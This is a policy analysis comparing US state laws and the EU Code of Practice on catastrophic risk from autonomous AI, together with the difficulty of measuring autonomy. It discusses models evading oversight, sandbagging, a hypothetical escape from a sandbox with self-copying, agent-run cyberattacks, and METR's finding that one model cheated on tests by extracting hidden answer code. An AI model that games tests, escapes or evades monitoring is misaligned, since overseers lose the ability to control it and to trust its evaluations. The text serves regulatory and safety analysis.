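The definition is substantively the same in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's version as "virtually identical" to the other two, and the statutory text supports this, including the list of crimes and the exclusions. All three states therefore treat the contractor's attack the same way, except to the extent that a court relies on California's instruction on interpretation.

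Illinois, like California and New York, lists murder, assault, extortion and "theft, including theft by false pretense", which means getting people to hand over property by lying to them. The list does not include fraud, but theft by false pretense covers a good deal of what most people would call fraud, such as an agent that collects payments on invented invoices. It doesn't obviously cover an agent that spreads a false rumour about a bank and causes a run on it, since the agent obtains nothing. Gluck's chart shortens the list to conduct that would "constitute a crime", which is much broader than the statutes.

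The same wording could still have different effects, because each state has its own criminal law. Assault in New York generally involves injuring someone, while in Illinois it means making someone fear violence, and the violence itself is a separate crime called battery. None of the three laws specifies which definitions of the listed crimes to use. In a law about mass casualties, a court would probably read "assault" broadly enough to include injuring people, so the difference may never matter.

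The larger differences are in the provisions around the definition. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts universities' academic research. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. That looks more like a protection in court than a change to the definition, since the developer must still consider risks that others would contribute to.

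California's SB 53 repeats the definition in its whistleblower protections, with similar wording but "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". Employees of a frontier developer who are responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents can therefore be protected when they report a danger from one of the company's smaller models, including one that can act alone. Illinois uses its ordinary definition for whistleblowers, so it protects those who report catastrophic risk only if the risk comes from a frontier model. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

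### Applying the definition before an attack

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, which can exist without any attack taking place. Large frontier developers must assess their models for risks that fit the definition, using thresholds they set themselves.

At that stage, nobody knows who will use the model or how closely they will watch it, so the developer has to consider what could foreseeably happen. A model that can wipe the freight companies' servers alone poses the risk of an unsupervised attack, even if a particular contractor would have approved each step. To assess that risk, the developer will test whether the model can find software flaws, move between computers and avoid detection. Most of the results will also apply to supervised attacks. For the most capable models, excluding supervised attacks therefore leaves a smaller gap than the example suggests.

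The gap is wider for a model that writes excellent attack code but loses track of the task after ten steps, so that a skilled person has to keep correcting it. Suppose it could cause $2 billion in damage with that person's help, but the attack would fail without it. The weapons clause would count a model's comparable help with a biological weapon, but the unsupervised-conduct clause doesn't count this attack. The developer could leave such attacks out of its assessment without misreading the statute. In effect, the definition sets a minimum level of autonomy for cyber risk but not for weapons, and it gives no way of measuring that level.

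A developer might also try to avoid the definition by designing its product to ask the user to approve every command. It could then argue that an attack through that product would always have human oversight. This argument would be weak where customers can connect the model to their own scaffold and remove the approval prompts. Even with the prompts in place, some users will foreseeably approve commands without reading them, so the developer would need evidence that users read what they approve.

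### Keeping autonomy out of coverage

The argument for using autonomy to define harm rather than coverage is that uncertainty about it does less damage there. A developer that knows it is covered, but can't tell whether inattentive approval is "meaningful", can include that scenario in its assessment with little extra work. A more thorough assessment wouldn't help a developer that didn't know whether the law applied to it at all. That developer would have to choose between complying with a law that might not cover it and risking a penalty.

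Section 22757.14 of SB 53, which sets up a yearly review by the Department of Technology, is the clearest evidence that California wanted coverage to be certain. The review, first due by 1 January 2027, covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It is meant to keep the first two at the frontier of AI development and the third focused on well-resourced companies. The department must consider thresholds in federal and international rules, and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. If federal law adopts a definition, the recommendations must align with it as far as it fits the purposes of California's law.

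The July draft would have let the Attorney General redefine the covered developers by regulation, guided by the same aims as the review: early, simple and verifiable coverage. According to the committee's September analysis, later amendments replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the department. The Legislature therefore has to pass a new law to change which developers are covered.

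Training compute suits those aims well. Suppose a company plans to run 30,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days gives about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold. The company can calculate this before training starts. An outsider with rough figures for the chips and the schedule can do the same calculation, though near the threshold a small error would change the answer. Revenue is even simpler to check, because the test uses the previous calendar year's figure.

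There is no comparable calculation for autonomy, and an outsider couldn't test for it without access to the model. Because autonomy is part of the definition of harm, the term can stay somewhat vague without leaving companies unsure whether the law covers them.

The yearly review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the department has no mandate to recommend a clearer version of "meaningful" or a definition of "cyberattack". California's Legislature could still amend either on its own initiative. The other two states have a broader process. New York's new office must report every year from 2028 and can recommend updates to any part of the law, and Illinois's agency must do the same by 2029. New York's office can also make rules to implement the law, which it could perhaps use to explain when an approval counts as meaningful. It presumably couldn't change the compute threshold,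 because the statute sets it.

The strongest objection to the design is that it excludes highly autonomous models below the compute threshold, such as the start-up's day-long agent, which was trained with 4 × 10^24 operations. If that agent wiped the freight companies' servers with nobody watching, the attack would meet the autonomy condition but fall outside all three states' definitions of catastrophic risk, because the agent is not a "frontier model". If the start-up had no larger model, these laws would not require it to assess the danger beforehand or report the attack afterwards.

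In SB 53's findings, California's lawmakers explain that they want to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledge that models from such companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. Waiting is reasonable if someone notices the risk in time. The July draft would have required the Attorney General to send the Legislature a proposal promptly on finding that less well-resourced developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The enacted review is narrower and focuses on keeping the definitions at the frontier.

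The law also leaves out the smaller models of large companies, which concern for small companies doesn't explain. A company with billions in revenue might train one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then use that model's answers to train a second with 3 × 10^25. The second could learn much of the first's skill at long tasks. Unlike the EU's rules, the states' rules for counting compute don't mention compute spent on generating training data. So the second model is probably below the threshold, even though its developer already has a framework, a safety team and a legal department.

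Under the July draft, that developer would also have had to consider its smaller models or explain why it was excluding them. The September analysis lists the removal of models below the threshold among the concessions to opponents. The July draft already spared large developers wasteful full assessments of their many minor models by letting them exclude models that posed no material catastrophic risk.

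This part of the objection is about the compute threshold, and a state could answer it without making autonomy a test for coverage. It could keep the unsupervised-conduct clause as it is and apply it to every foundation model that a large frontier developer makes. The start-up's agent would still not be covered, because its developer has never trained a frontier model. To cover it, a state would have to lower the threshold for all developers or let an official designate particular models, as the EU has done.

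## What covered developers must do about autonomous behaviour

The EU and the US states differ more in their coverage rules than in what they require covered developers to do about autonomy. Both require a large company that trains one of the most advanced models to study how the model could escape human control, and both let the company decide how much autonomy is too much. The remaining differences are mostly in how far anyone outside the company can challenge that decision.

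### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties. They must evaluate the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks it creates in the EU; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The article doesn't mention autonomy, so a provider relying on this article alone would have to work out what to test.

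The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in the detail with ten commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's stated objectives. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

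At a minimum, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. The assessment must cover loss of control, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication and a model's autonomous creation of other AI systems. Unlike the states' definition of catastrophic risk, the Code sets no minimum amount of harm.

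### What the Code requires for agents

In its FAQ answer on agents, the European Commission cites seven provisions of the Code as examples of how the risk duties deal with autonomy. The wholesaler's invoice agent illustrates each one.

| Provision | In plain words | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 5 | Consider how well the model can operate on its own | Can it pursue a debtor for a month without help? |
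| Appendix 1.3.1, point 7 | Consider how well it plans and forecasts over long periods | Can it revise an instalment plan after a missed payment? |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 1 | Consider which tools, computing power and physical systems it can reach | The mailbox and the accounting software |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 4 | Consider how closely people oversee it | An employee clicks "send", or the owner reads a summary on Fridays |
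| Appendix 1.3.3, point 12 | Consider how it interacts with other AI | It negotiates with an agent that the debtor uses |
| Appendix 3.2, second paragraph | Test the model with realistic tools and scaffolds | Testers give it a mailbox and a set of accounts |
| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Consider safeguards for groups of agents, such as ways to identify them | The debtor's agent can tell which model it is dealing with |

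Appendix 1.3 lists sources of risk that a signatory has to take into account. It sets no limits, so a provider can find that its model is highly autonomous and still release it. The Code lists the ability to operate autonomously under capabilities, and tool access and human oversight under a separate heading for circumstances that affect the risk. This roughly matches the distinction between what training makes possible and what a scaffold permits.

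Measure 5.1 is weaker on agents than the table might suggest. It requires appropriate safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, but it lists agent-specific techniques only as examples, so a signatory could comply without using any of them.

Appendix 3.2 is stricter. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the people likely to misuse it could. They must also test the model as it is expected to be used, including with scaffolds and tools that the provider plans or is considering. If the provider knows that customers already connect similar models to their accounts, and can't rule out the same use of its own model, the tests must reflect that use. This last requirement covers only uses "known to the Signatory", so it may miss a scaffold that one customer builds privately.

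The tests must also minimise the risk of "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs below its ability. This is particularly relevant to loss of control, because a model that can evade oversight might also be able to hide that ability from its testers.

The Code also deals with a model that becomes more autonomous without retraining. Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change, such as access to additional tools, has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. If the provider is making the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. California's nearest equivalent applies to a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. A new set of tools may not count as a modification of the model, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides what counts.

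The security rules also cover autonomous behaviour. The Code's definition of "insider threats" includes AI models as well as employees, and one listed protection is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

### Setting the tiers

For loss of control, a signatory to the Code must define risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. The Code doesn't specify how many hours of independent work should put a model in a given tier, so the signatory chooses the threshold and justifies it.

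Under Measure 4.1, the provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that may fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to reduce it before going ahead, which can mean withholding the model or recalling one already on the market.

A company under pressure to release a product has a reason to set its tiers high. To limit this, the Code requires signatories to divide responsibility for risk among different people. A signatory can comply, for example, by having an executive who monitors risk management but doesn't run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these rules, concentrates on the measure that assigns the roles because it most needs clarifying.

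### The states' frameworks and internal-use reports

Section 22757.12 of SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model committing crimes without supervision or evading control, so a developer needs a way to judge when its models become capable of either.

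The statute doesn't require those thresholds to be measurable, and it has no rule about safety margins or unreached tiers. It also doesn't forbid a developer from releasing a model that crosses a threshold. The developer must review its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy, but the statute leaves that decision to the developer.

A developer that promises in its framework to hold back certain models must keep that promise. Under section 22757.15, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty gives the framework some force, but it also gives developers a reason to draft vaguely. A promise that "we will not deploy a model that works unsupervised for a week" is much easier to break than one that "we will consider autonomy as part of a holistic review".

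The developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. It must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's basic report covers facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, so it doesn't have to discuss autonomy.

The states' rules on internal use are stronger than the Code in one respect. A company's own coding agent might have access to its training computers long before customers can use the model. A large developer in California must address the risks of internal use in its framework and also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of them, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The Code requires lighter evaluations throughout development, but the full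 report on a model isn't due at the AI Office until the model reaches the market. A model that stays inside the company for a year could therefore appear in several Californian summaries before the AI Office receives a report on it.

The Californian summaries may be short, though, and the statute doesn't prescribe particular tests. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers can't compare one company's account with another's.

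### Who checks the developer's work

Illinois has much the same framework and internal-use duties as California, and auditors will check each year how developers carry them out. According to the law firm Cooley, the auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, assesses its internal controls, identifies material deviations and recommends improvements where appropriate.

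| | EU, for signatories of the Code | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | AI Office gets the full text within five business days of its approval; the public may get a summary | Public, with redactions | Public |
| Assessment before release | AI Office gets a full report; the public may get a summary | Public gets summaries | Public gets summaries |
| Internal use | Report to AI Office describes how the company has used the model | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services | Summary to the state's emergency management agency |
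| Outside check | Independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions | Developer describes its use of third parties | Auditor examines the company's compliance |

An evaluator in the EU might give a model tools and observe whether it tries to disable its monitoring, whereas an auditor in Illinois would check whether the company ran the tests it promised and followed its own rules afterwards. A company with excellent records could therefore do well in the audit even if it had chosen its threshold badly.

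Cooley expects auditors to do more than check the paperwork, such as judging model safety and whether safeguards work. Auditors who take that view of their role could criticise a threshold directly. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so the criticism could become public.

The AI Office receives far more evidence than any state agency. The report on a model must include all the evaluation results relevant to understanding its risks, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can therefore see what the model did in a test as well as what the provider concluded. But the Code requires public summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so people outside the AI Office may learn more from a Californian transparency report.

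### How OpenAI answers both systems

A developer can use one document in both California and the EU. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves as the company's framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

The section on loss of control combines the wording of the two systems. It covers being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model, which comes from the Code, and a model evading the controls of a developer or user, which comes from California. It also covers the crimes on California's list, if a model commits them autonomously. Cyberattacks are in a separate category based on the Code's wording, without California's autonomy condition. That category covers the attack on the freight companies in which the contractor approved every command, but California's definition probably excludes it.

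If a company operates in both markets and writes one framework, the EU rules may fill a gap in the state laws. California can't count on this, because OpenAI could write separate frameworks, and it's unclear whether the state could enforce the parts of a combined framework that go beyond catastrophic risk.

OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers. A first-tier model can reliably complete complex tasks but falls short of expert humans. A second-tier model is broadly equivalent to an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection. A third-tier model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and "can operate autonomously for extended, sustained periods of time". It is also stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

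Autonomy is therefore only one part of the highest tier. On a natural reading, a model that could work alone for a month would not reach that tier if the company could still see everything the model was doing. That makes some sense, because people have a better chance of stopping an agent they can observe. But a fast agent could cause serious damage before anyone watching it reacted.

The threshold also has no number, so "extended, sustained periods" could mean two days or two months. OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", except for risks from AI self-improvement. This wording alone doesn't seem to meet the Code's requirement for measurable tiers. The fuller framework that goes to the AI Office may contain figures, since the public document only summarises it, but in California the public document is the framework itself.

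OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. As a precaution, it has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. But the final decision is a "holistic judgment", so the company can be stricter or more lenient than its tiers.

The tiers may also change. OpenAI (2026) describes an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting this policy by August, after its Astra model came close to a critical cyber threshold. California's 30-day publication rule would apply if the rewrite led to a material change in the framework OpenAI publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic's SB 53 framework also has tiers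 and covers AI sabotage together with loss of control.

### If the threshold is too high

Suppose a developer sets its top tier for loss of control at 30 days of unsupervised work. A new model can work unsupervised for only six days, but during testing it escapes its sandbox and copies itself to an outside server. The developer wants to release the model.

In California, the Attorney General would have trouble stopping the release, because the developer has published a threshold, applied it and summarised the results. If the developer left the escape out of its summary, the state could argue that the summary was materially misleading. If it disclosed the escape but called the risk low, the state would have to show that this assessment was false or misleading, and the developer could reply that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The Attorney General might instead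 argue that a threshold which misses such a model fails the statute's requirement to "identify" dangerous capabilities. That is plausible, but a court would find little in the statute to help it decide where the threshold should have been.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is the weaker part of the statute, because SB 53 gives no state agency a right to test a model. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

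An Illinois auditor could recommend a lower threshold, but Cooley's account of the law doesn't suggest that the developer would have to adopt it.

A signatory in the EU would find it harder to rely on the 30-day tier. Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to consider everything it learned from the assessment, so it has to address the escape even though the model hasn't reached the tier. It also has to explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission can reject that explanation, because a provider that follows the Code may still breach Article 55.

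The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

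Those powers help only if someone at the AI Office notices the problem. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who led the drafting supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) mentions "AI acting outside human control" among the risks that the rules address. It also announces a lead scientific adviser, whose work will include model testing and evaluation. For the 30-day tier, the office may have very little time to act, because the provider can submit its report on the day of release. If the office considers that the provider is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, as long as the provider promptly sends an interim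 version with its reasons for going ahead.

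## Whether autonomy can be measured well enough to trigger obligations

An official who doubts a company's 30-day tier, or who wants to designate the start-up's day-long agent, needs a measurement that would survive a challenge in court. But "day-long" could mean that the agent runs for a day, that it finishes work that would take a person a day, or that people leave it alone for a day. Researchers have tried to measure all three, and the results can differ widely for the same model.

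### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which measures work by how long it would take a person. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced it in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trades run 30 times faster.

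The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Next, they ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

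Here p is the agent's probability of success, t is the length of the task in human time, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 10 minutes to 20 lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from 10 hours to 20.

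METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they would take a person. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can act alone for two hours, though it is commonly read that way. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, and METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The wholesaler's invoice agent could therefore work unsupervised for a month on a model with a horizon of under an hour, because each email and payment is a short job. A law that relied on the time horizon would miss that kind of autonomy.

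### One model, several legal answers

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. Both figures come from the same curve, so together they give β. With natural logarithms, β × (ln 289 − ln 27) = ln 4, so β is about 0.58. The curve then predicts success on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

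Suppose a legislature put heavier duties on any model with a horizon above two hours.

| Success rate in the law | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Above two hours? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | Yes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | No |
| 90% | About 7 minutes, calculated from the curve | No |

It isn't obvious which row the law should use. An attacker can try again after a failure, so a success rate of 50% or even less may be enough to make a model dangerous. A company deciding whether an agent can pay its suppliers unsupervised would want a rate well above 90%, but Kwa and colleagues couldn't confidently measure a 95% horizon with the tasks they had.

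The law couldn't choose one success rate and convert to another later, because the ratio between the time horizons at the two rates varies between models. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses a ratio of four. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was almost eleven. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on which success rate the law names.

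Even at 50%, the provider could argue that the model falls below the two-hour line, because METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

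The estimates also change when METR improves its methods. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new suite, and the results generally stayed within the earlier intervals. In March, it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Such corrections are normal in research, but if legal duties depended on these estimates, a provider might spend several months complying with duties that the corrected figure would not have triggered.

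Equal multiples may also be unequal steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. The 27-minute figure for Claude Opus 4.5 lies in the range where difficulty hardly changes, and a slight improvement in a model there could increase its horizon a lot. A legal threshold of, say, 15 minutes at 80% success would therefore probably be a bad choice.

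### Whose time, and on what work

"Skilled human time" depends on which human is timed. When Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor ten hours could therefore take a maintainer anywhere from 33 minutes to two hours. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', and METR suggests thinking of the human as a new hire or freelancer. A statute could adopt that reading, but it would then have to specify how much the freelancer knows.

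Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's sample of human testers is very small and biased. He also argues that the tasks are unrealistic, because a computer scores them all, none involves other agents and very few penalize mistakes. METR accepts much of the second point. Its researchers found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both.

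METR extended its tests in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review account. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Yet on the main measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a work week long, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits The Information with the figure.

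If that figure is right, it is far from what OpenAI sees in its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded in October on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success rates also differed by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for running finished models. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates, and researchers may have used several models.

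*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. That seems a fair warning to employers, but it is less reassuring to regulators, because some dangerous work resembles the test suite more than it resembles research. Someone breaking into a network quickly finds out whether a step worked, and nobody has to judge whether the result is insightful. The time horizon for cyber risk could therefore be closer to METR's figure than to OpenAI's.

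### Cheating and scaffolds

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon then depended on how METR treated those runs:

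| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If the legal threshold were 24 hours, the model would be below it by METR's standard method and far above it by the other two. The standard method counts cheating as failure, so more cheating shortens the measured horizon and could let a provider escape heavier duties. That would be an odd incentive, because a model that breaks into its own test to find the answer shows the kind of initiative that worries regulators.

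METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, partly because the suite contains few very long tasks. It labels all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Testers need tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do to place it on the curve. A legal threshold of one working week would have been untestable on that suite, however good the rest of the method was.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. When the single number failed, the evaluators weighed several kinds of evidence, much as the Commission would have to do under Annex XIII.

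The choice of scaffold can change a model's score even when nobody cheats. Suppose a model completes 60% of the tasks in a test with a basic scaffold, and 90% with one that keeps a better record of what the model has already tried. If a law set its threshold at 80%, whether the model met it would depend on which scaffold the tester used.

Before its main test, METR picks a scaffold for each model by trying scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, and fixes failures that seem spurious. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most models ran in METR's own scaffold, but METR altered it slightly for two early reasoning models. Adapting the scaffold to the model is reasonable for finding out what each model can do. A regulator comparing companies might prefer one standard scaffold, at the risk of underestimating a model that customers will run in a better one. The EU Code requires evaluations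 to draw out as much capability as a likely misuser could, which favours using the stronger scaffold.

### Compute as a substitute

Training compute avoids most of these difficulties. Nobody has to choose a success rate or a scaffold, and a model can't cheat on it. But it can rank models in the wrong order. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. METR estimates GPT-5's 50% horizon at around 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with around 110 minutes for o3, one of the leading models of spring 2025. This put GPT-5 among the leading models on long tasks, but a compute threshold set between it and GPT-4.5 would have covered only GPT-4.5.

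One pair of models doesn't make compute useless, and Epoch's figure is an outsider's estimate. A low enough threshold would cover both models, along with many weaker ones. But a model's training compute is the same in every scaffold, so no compute threshold could capture the difference a scaffold makes. Compute is a decent sign that a developer works at a scale where dangerous abilities are plausible, but it doesn't show whether a particular agent will keep working without supervision.

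### Autonomy in use

That last question is about deployment, and a provider can study it by looking at what customers do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and 998,481 actions by other agents that customers had built on its models. A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts work until it stops or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

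For comparison, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. The two aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures the difficulty of a task rather than elapsed time, but Anthropic concludes that people give its models less freedom than they could handle. The increase in elapsed time was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. This suggests that autonomy grew partly because users trusted the agent more and gave it harder work, changes that neither a compute total nor a test before release would show.

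People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues against laws that require approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since approval prompts slow its product down. But if experienced users do watch more closely while approving less, the number of approvals is a poor measure of oversight. The state laws require "meaningful" oversight, which could include watching an agent without approving each action.

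However, turn length would be a strange legal trigger. A faster model finishes sooner and so looks less autonomous. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of users had doubled. A provider's legal duties shouldn't change because its new users have smaller projects.

Anthropic sees much less outside Claude Code. It can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session, and it doesn't know whether a person later reviews the result or whether a trade the agent orders is real. Claude classified 73% of the actions as involving a human in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because manual checks found that Claude sometimes classified actions as involving a human when none was involved. A regulator could use such data to notice that agents are moving into hospitals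 or banks, but the data would arrive only after release and would come from the company with the most to lose.

### Autonomy levels and code inspection

Other researchers have proposed grading agents by level, as engineers do with self-driving cars. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes scales based on the agent's task performance, its role towards the user, or the user's role towards it. Scales of the last kind range from the user as operator to the user as observer. They would capture how the wholesaler's invoice agent changed while its model stayed the same. Assigning a level is difficult, however. *Defining AI Agents* separates autonomy from capability, meaning performance on benchmarks, but reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

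One alternative is to read the agent's code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a software framework for agents, without running any of them. They assigned one of three levels to each of five attributes, which were the actions an agent can take, the environment it works in, how its parts interact, when it consults a person, and how well a user can see what it is doing. Consultation is easy to score because an AutoGen setting determines whether an agent always waits for a human, waits only at the end or never waits. Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy score for consultation.

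Three researchers scored the applications separately. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for a first attempt. But agreement on actions was only 0.30, because customers can add their own tools, and what an agent can do is surely one of the facts a regulator most needs to establish. The setting for human approval can also mislead, because one agent may consult the user while several others run unsupervised.

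Inspecting an agent's code costs little and avoids running a dangerous agent in a test. An inspector could see that the invoice agent has permission to record payments without approval, which no time horizon would reveal. But the inspector couldn't see how the agent behaves when a debtor sends an unexpected reply. Inspection also requires access to code that often belongs to a customer, so it suits rules for people who deploy agents better than rules for companies that train models.

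The same is true of *Soei* (2026), which proposes levels for coding agents from L0, where a person applies every change, to L4, where the agent merges and deploys code within a policy. An agent gets a level for one class of task after meeting set standards of evidence, and loses it automatically if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. A software company could run such a scheme for its own agents, but an AI regulator would struggle to run one for every customer of every model.

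### A threshold or one factor among several

The evidence doesn't support a fixed autonomy threshold that triggers obligations by itself. A legislature could settle some of the difficulties by writing the task suite, success rate, scaffold and treatment of cheating into the law. That would make the rule clear, but a model scoring just above the threshold still wouldn't reliably be more autonomous than one scoring just below it. The threshold would also become outdated quickly. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, so a threshold that only the best model passed in January would cover models with an eighth of the leader's horizon by the next January.

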